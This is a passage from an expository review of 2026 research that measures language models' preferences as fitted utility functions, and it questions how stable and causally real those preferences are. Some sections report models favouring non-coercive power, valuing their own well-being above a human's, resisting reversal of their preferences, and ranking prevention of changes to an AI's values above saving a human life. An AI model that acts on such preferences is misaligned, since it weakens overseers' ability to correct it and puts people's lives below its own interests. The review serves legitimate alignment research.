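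## Utility functions measured in language models

Hibbard expected designers to write an AI's utility function and then work out its consequences. Developers of language models train a model to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, without writing a utility function for it. Any preferences the model has come from this training, so researchers have to estimate a utility function from its choices.

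A fitted utility of this kind helps us predict consequences only if it stays roughly the same across situations and if the model acts on it. Experiments in 2026 cast doubt on both conditions.

### Turning choices into numbers

Much of this work builds on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about them all, so a program concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value or whose outcomes had come up less often.

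The same model may answer the same question differently from one time to the next. The researchers therefore gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome *x* has an average μx and a spread σx. This is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

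where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model chooses *x* 76 per cent of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 92 per cent. With a gap of 1 and spreads of 2, it is only 64 per cent. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the recorded answers, and the researchers check the result on comparisons they held back.

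Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the gaps between utilities from choices between gambles, while the gaps in this function come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. The two measures may disagree. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including gambles among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and comparing the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. They found the same trend when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as in a comparison of a party's election victory with victories by its possible candidates.

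### How consistent the choices are

If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, like the academic's three contracts. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the probability of a cycle at below 1 per cent for the largest models. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices more accurately in models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test. The "Hot Mess" study measured the consistency of models' errors instead, and found that larger models were not reliably more consistent. The two results are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes when solving problems.

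The method removes one kind of inconsistency before testing for others. Some models answer "A" to a difficult comparison whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which the researchers treat as indifference. They defend the step by showing that it helps the fitted utilities predict other choices. But an even split could also reflect a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Slightly improving one of the options would help distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

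A later paper, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), finds cyclic patterns, across models and subjects, that no single ranking can explain. A mix of consistent rankings can produce such patterns, as it did on the company board that voted in a cycle even though each member had a consistent ranking. A model that used each of the board's three rankings a third of the time would choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often. A Thurstonian fit cannot reproduce this pattern, because μx would have to be higher than μy, μy higher than μz, and μz higher than μx. In the paper's tests, a mixture of several rankings often predicted held-back choices better than one ranking did.

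The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Most sets of three outcomes drawn from a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids are easy to rank, so cycles will be rare even if the model ranks outcomes of similar value inconsistently. Those close comparisons are often the ones people care about, such as whose life to save.

### Exchange rates between lives

The result that drew the most alarming conclusions concerns how models trade one group's lives against another's. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

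U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of one life, and *a* determines how fast utility rises with N. Two groups of people are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The researchers also found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly.

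An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect only a mild bias between countries if the model's choices depend weakly on the number of people saved. Suppose that *a* is 0.3 for both countries and every spread is 1. The model would then choose to save ten Americans over one American only 69 per cent of the time. If it also chose to save one Japanese person over one American 69 per cent of the time, the exchange rate would be ten to one. With *a* at 1, the same preference between nationalities would give a rate of two to one.

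Other results bear on the instrumental goals that Bostrom listed. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and compared these scores with the fitted utilities. Models of all abilities moderately favoured non-coercive power. More capable models tended to rank coercive power lower, although some still favoured it. More capable models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Hibbard's proof about self-modification would lead us to expect this from a maximiser, but the researchers say the result does not show that present models resist attempts to change them.

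### Changing a fitted utility

The same researchers tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters voted as each of six Americans, using profiles from census data. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the votes, which raised its agreement with the majority on held-back questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

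This shows that fairly simple training can change a fitted utility. However, the target was a language model's impression of the American public, and the test used the same kind of forced choice as the training. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The small model named the option with its highest fitted utility 36.6 per cent of the time before the training, and the top option under its new utilities 30.0 per cent of the time afterwards. The largest models in the main study, which had no such training, named their top option more than 60 per cent of the time.

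Fitted utilities can therefore predict answers in a different format. But a model that names a painting is still answering a question about what it would prefer. The researchers also trained probes to read the utilities from the models' internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. Finding this information inside a model does not establish that it guides the model's behavior, as with the maze that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

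### Whether the utilities belong to the model or the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

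None of these changes gave the model a different reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version had no task. The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

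The researchers used 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, powers for AI, world events and the model's own future. Each model chose between every pair of outcomes 20 times in each context, for a total of 122,500 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. World events changed rank least, while animals, human lives and the model's own future changed more. For six of seven world regions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing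 the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The exchange rates between outcomes also varied with context. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other and compared the ratios across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. When they compared human lives with large sums of money, the largest was 1.89 times the smallest.

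These figures probably overstate the typical change. The largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing real has changed, and for the median pair, the average difference between two contexts was only 1.55 times. Dividing utilities also requires a zero point, which the researchers set at "no change". An outcome barely better than no change has a utility close to zero, so a shift from 0.1 to 0.2 halves any ratio with that utility as its denominator. These ratios are also not the rate that Mazeika and colleagues calculated from their curves, so multiplying the ten-to-one figure by 2.47 would be a mistake.

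The evidence that context matters at all is stronger. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to compare 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. They then tested one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to see whether other changes had as much effect as the context:

| What the researchers changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task the model was doing | 22 of 60 (37%) |
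| The wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The randomness of the model's sampling | 8 of 150 (5%) |

When there is no real difference, a test at the usual threshold still finds one about 5 per cent of the time, so the result in the last row is what chance alone would produce.

The neutral version's utilities differed more from the rest than those of any other context except Reddit. Asking the model directly which world it prefers is also a context, and an unusual one, since people seldom use models that way. The neutral version is therefore not clearly the model's real view, nor are the others clearly distortions of it.

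The effect also does not depend on letting the model reason first. The general patterns were the same when Trhlik and colleagues repeated their experiments with one-word answers, even though *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes such answers as the product of quick association rather than deliberation. One-word answers might otherwise seem a poor guide to a model's considered preferences.

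They could not determine why the choices changed. The model's own preferences might change with the task, or it might be predicting what a Reddit user or a teacher would want to read, much as a novelist can write a cruel character without becoming cruel. In either case, if an AI agent's decisions follow the character it is playing, people affected by those decisions will be subject to that character's preferences.

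### Whether the models work harder for what they prefer

Even a stable fitted utility would be little help in predicting consequences if the model never acted on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, act on their fitted utilities. They first fitted utilities for outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average and at least 88.9 per cent in every case.

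The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

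Over 8,400 pairs, leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so this is no better than a coin toss. The researchers used the same tasks and judges to see whether anything else could change the quality of the work:

| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
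| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Direct plea for effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first row alone would not prove much. If a maximiser has no reason to save effort, it should write the best essay it can for any outcome it prefers to losing, whether that outcome is its favourite or a mediocre one. But the third row shows that the models could have written better essays for the outcomes they supposedly wanted. Essays written after a plea for effort beat those written after the ordinary prompt about the children's hospital three times out of four, while essays written for a highly ranked outcome did not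 beat them.

Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Even a promise to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

The models could have preferences and still produce this result. They may not have believed in the sponsor. Developers also train assistants to give every user good work, which could keep a preference from showing in the quality of that work. And many of the low-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving people from a less favoured country. In the last row, harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with did make the work worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So a stated consequence can affect how well a model writes, at least where training has given the model a reason to respond to it.

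### Advice, diagnosis and games

Preferences may show up more clearly in what a model recommends. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks, which fits the essay results. Advising someone where to donate means choosing between outcomes, as answering the original questions did, whereas writing a better essay means applying a preference to a different kind of task.

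Researchers can also fit a utility function to a model's decisions, without asking which worlds it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical diagnosis. A model sees a patient's details, estimates the probability of a disease, and separately decides whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then work out what utility function would explain its decisions.

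Suppose a missed illness carries a loss of 4, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.5. If the patient has a 60 per cent chance of being ill, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The model should therefore diagnose the illness. If it defers instead, its loss for deferring must be less than 0.4. Observing many such decisions narrows down the losses, but only relative to one another.

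Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their own costs, and compared how many decisions each set of costs could explain:

| Model | Decisions that match the fitted costs | Decisions that match the costs the model stated for the case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 60.4% |

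The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which is easy to fit with some set of costs. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs were hardly better than the model's own account. Still, predictions based on the stated priorities of GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1 would often have been wrong.

When a model was told which costs to use, its fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved the wrong way in a quarter of settings for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and an eighth with high reasoning. A smaller change, adding the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, had a surprisingly large effect. The model deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although it had no new evidence about the patient.

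Games are a harder test because several aims conflict in a single decision. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play three games with a partner who followed a fixed rule. In one game, each token a player gives away returns part of its value to the player and a larger benefit to the pair. If the player gets back 0.5 per token and the partner gets 0.8, giving away ten tokens leaves the player 5 worse off and the partner 8 better off. A player that cares equally about both will give all ten, while one that cares only about itself will give none.

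The researchers also gave the models 15 separate tests of preferences, such as dividing money or paying to help the environment. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. The models weighted a partner's money about as heavily as their own in these tests, but gave it almost no weight in the games. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. The difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot be the whole explanation.

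Abels and colleagues instructed language models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities and fitted a description of the models' behaviour under each set in one game. They then used that description, without adjustment, to predict choices in another game. In most cases, this was at least as accurate as assuming that the model perfectly pursued the priorities in its instructions. The description also included habits, such as repeating the last move or looking only one round ahead, so the accuracy isn't due to the utility function alone. And because the priorities came from instructions, the result is better evidence of how models carry out an assigned goal than of any goals of their own.

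### What the models might want

These results suggest that language models' answers about which worlds they prefer don't reveal a general motive. They are weaker evidence for the broader reading that models have no real goals, and that a fitted utility summarises how they judge descriptions of outcomes. The essay experiment supports the broader reading. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models as similar desires would motivate an animal. But "no real goals" is too strong, because models refuse some requests, write worse for harmful causes and, without any assigned priorities, favoured their own payoff in all three games.

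It is also possible that the preferences are real and the essay test fails to detect them. Writing an essay for a prize that a sponsor may not pay is an indirect way to save a life. An agent with control of a charity's budget could act on the same preference directly, and the donation results suggest that it might. This is worth testing, but anyone who holds the view should name the situations in which the preference ought to appear, so that a failed prediction can count against it.

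Most of the evidence fits the view that models' preferences depend on what they are doing. This view accounts for the rankings that shift between a school essay and a video script, the doctor's assistant that defers less once it is given a number, and the players who are generous in a questionnaire but selfish in a game. However, a separate utility function for every context could fit any behaviour, just as one function over whole histories can. The view is therefore useful only if preferences measured in one setting predict choices in some others, as they did between the games.

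If this is right, someone who wants to predict what a model will decide about hospital patients should fit its utilities to medical decisions in realistic conditions rather than to unrelated questions. Even then, the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved still apply when conditions change. More capable models also may not settle into a single set of preferences. Of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama model was the least. Zhou and Ackerman left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost, so we still don't know whether those models would work harder for an outcome they prefer.
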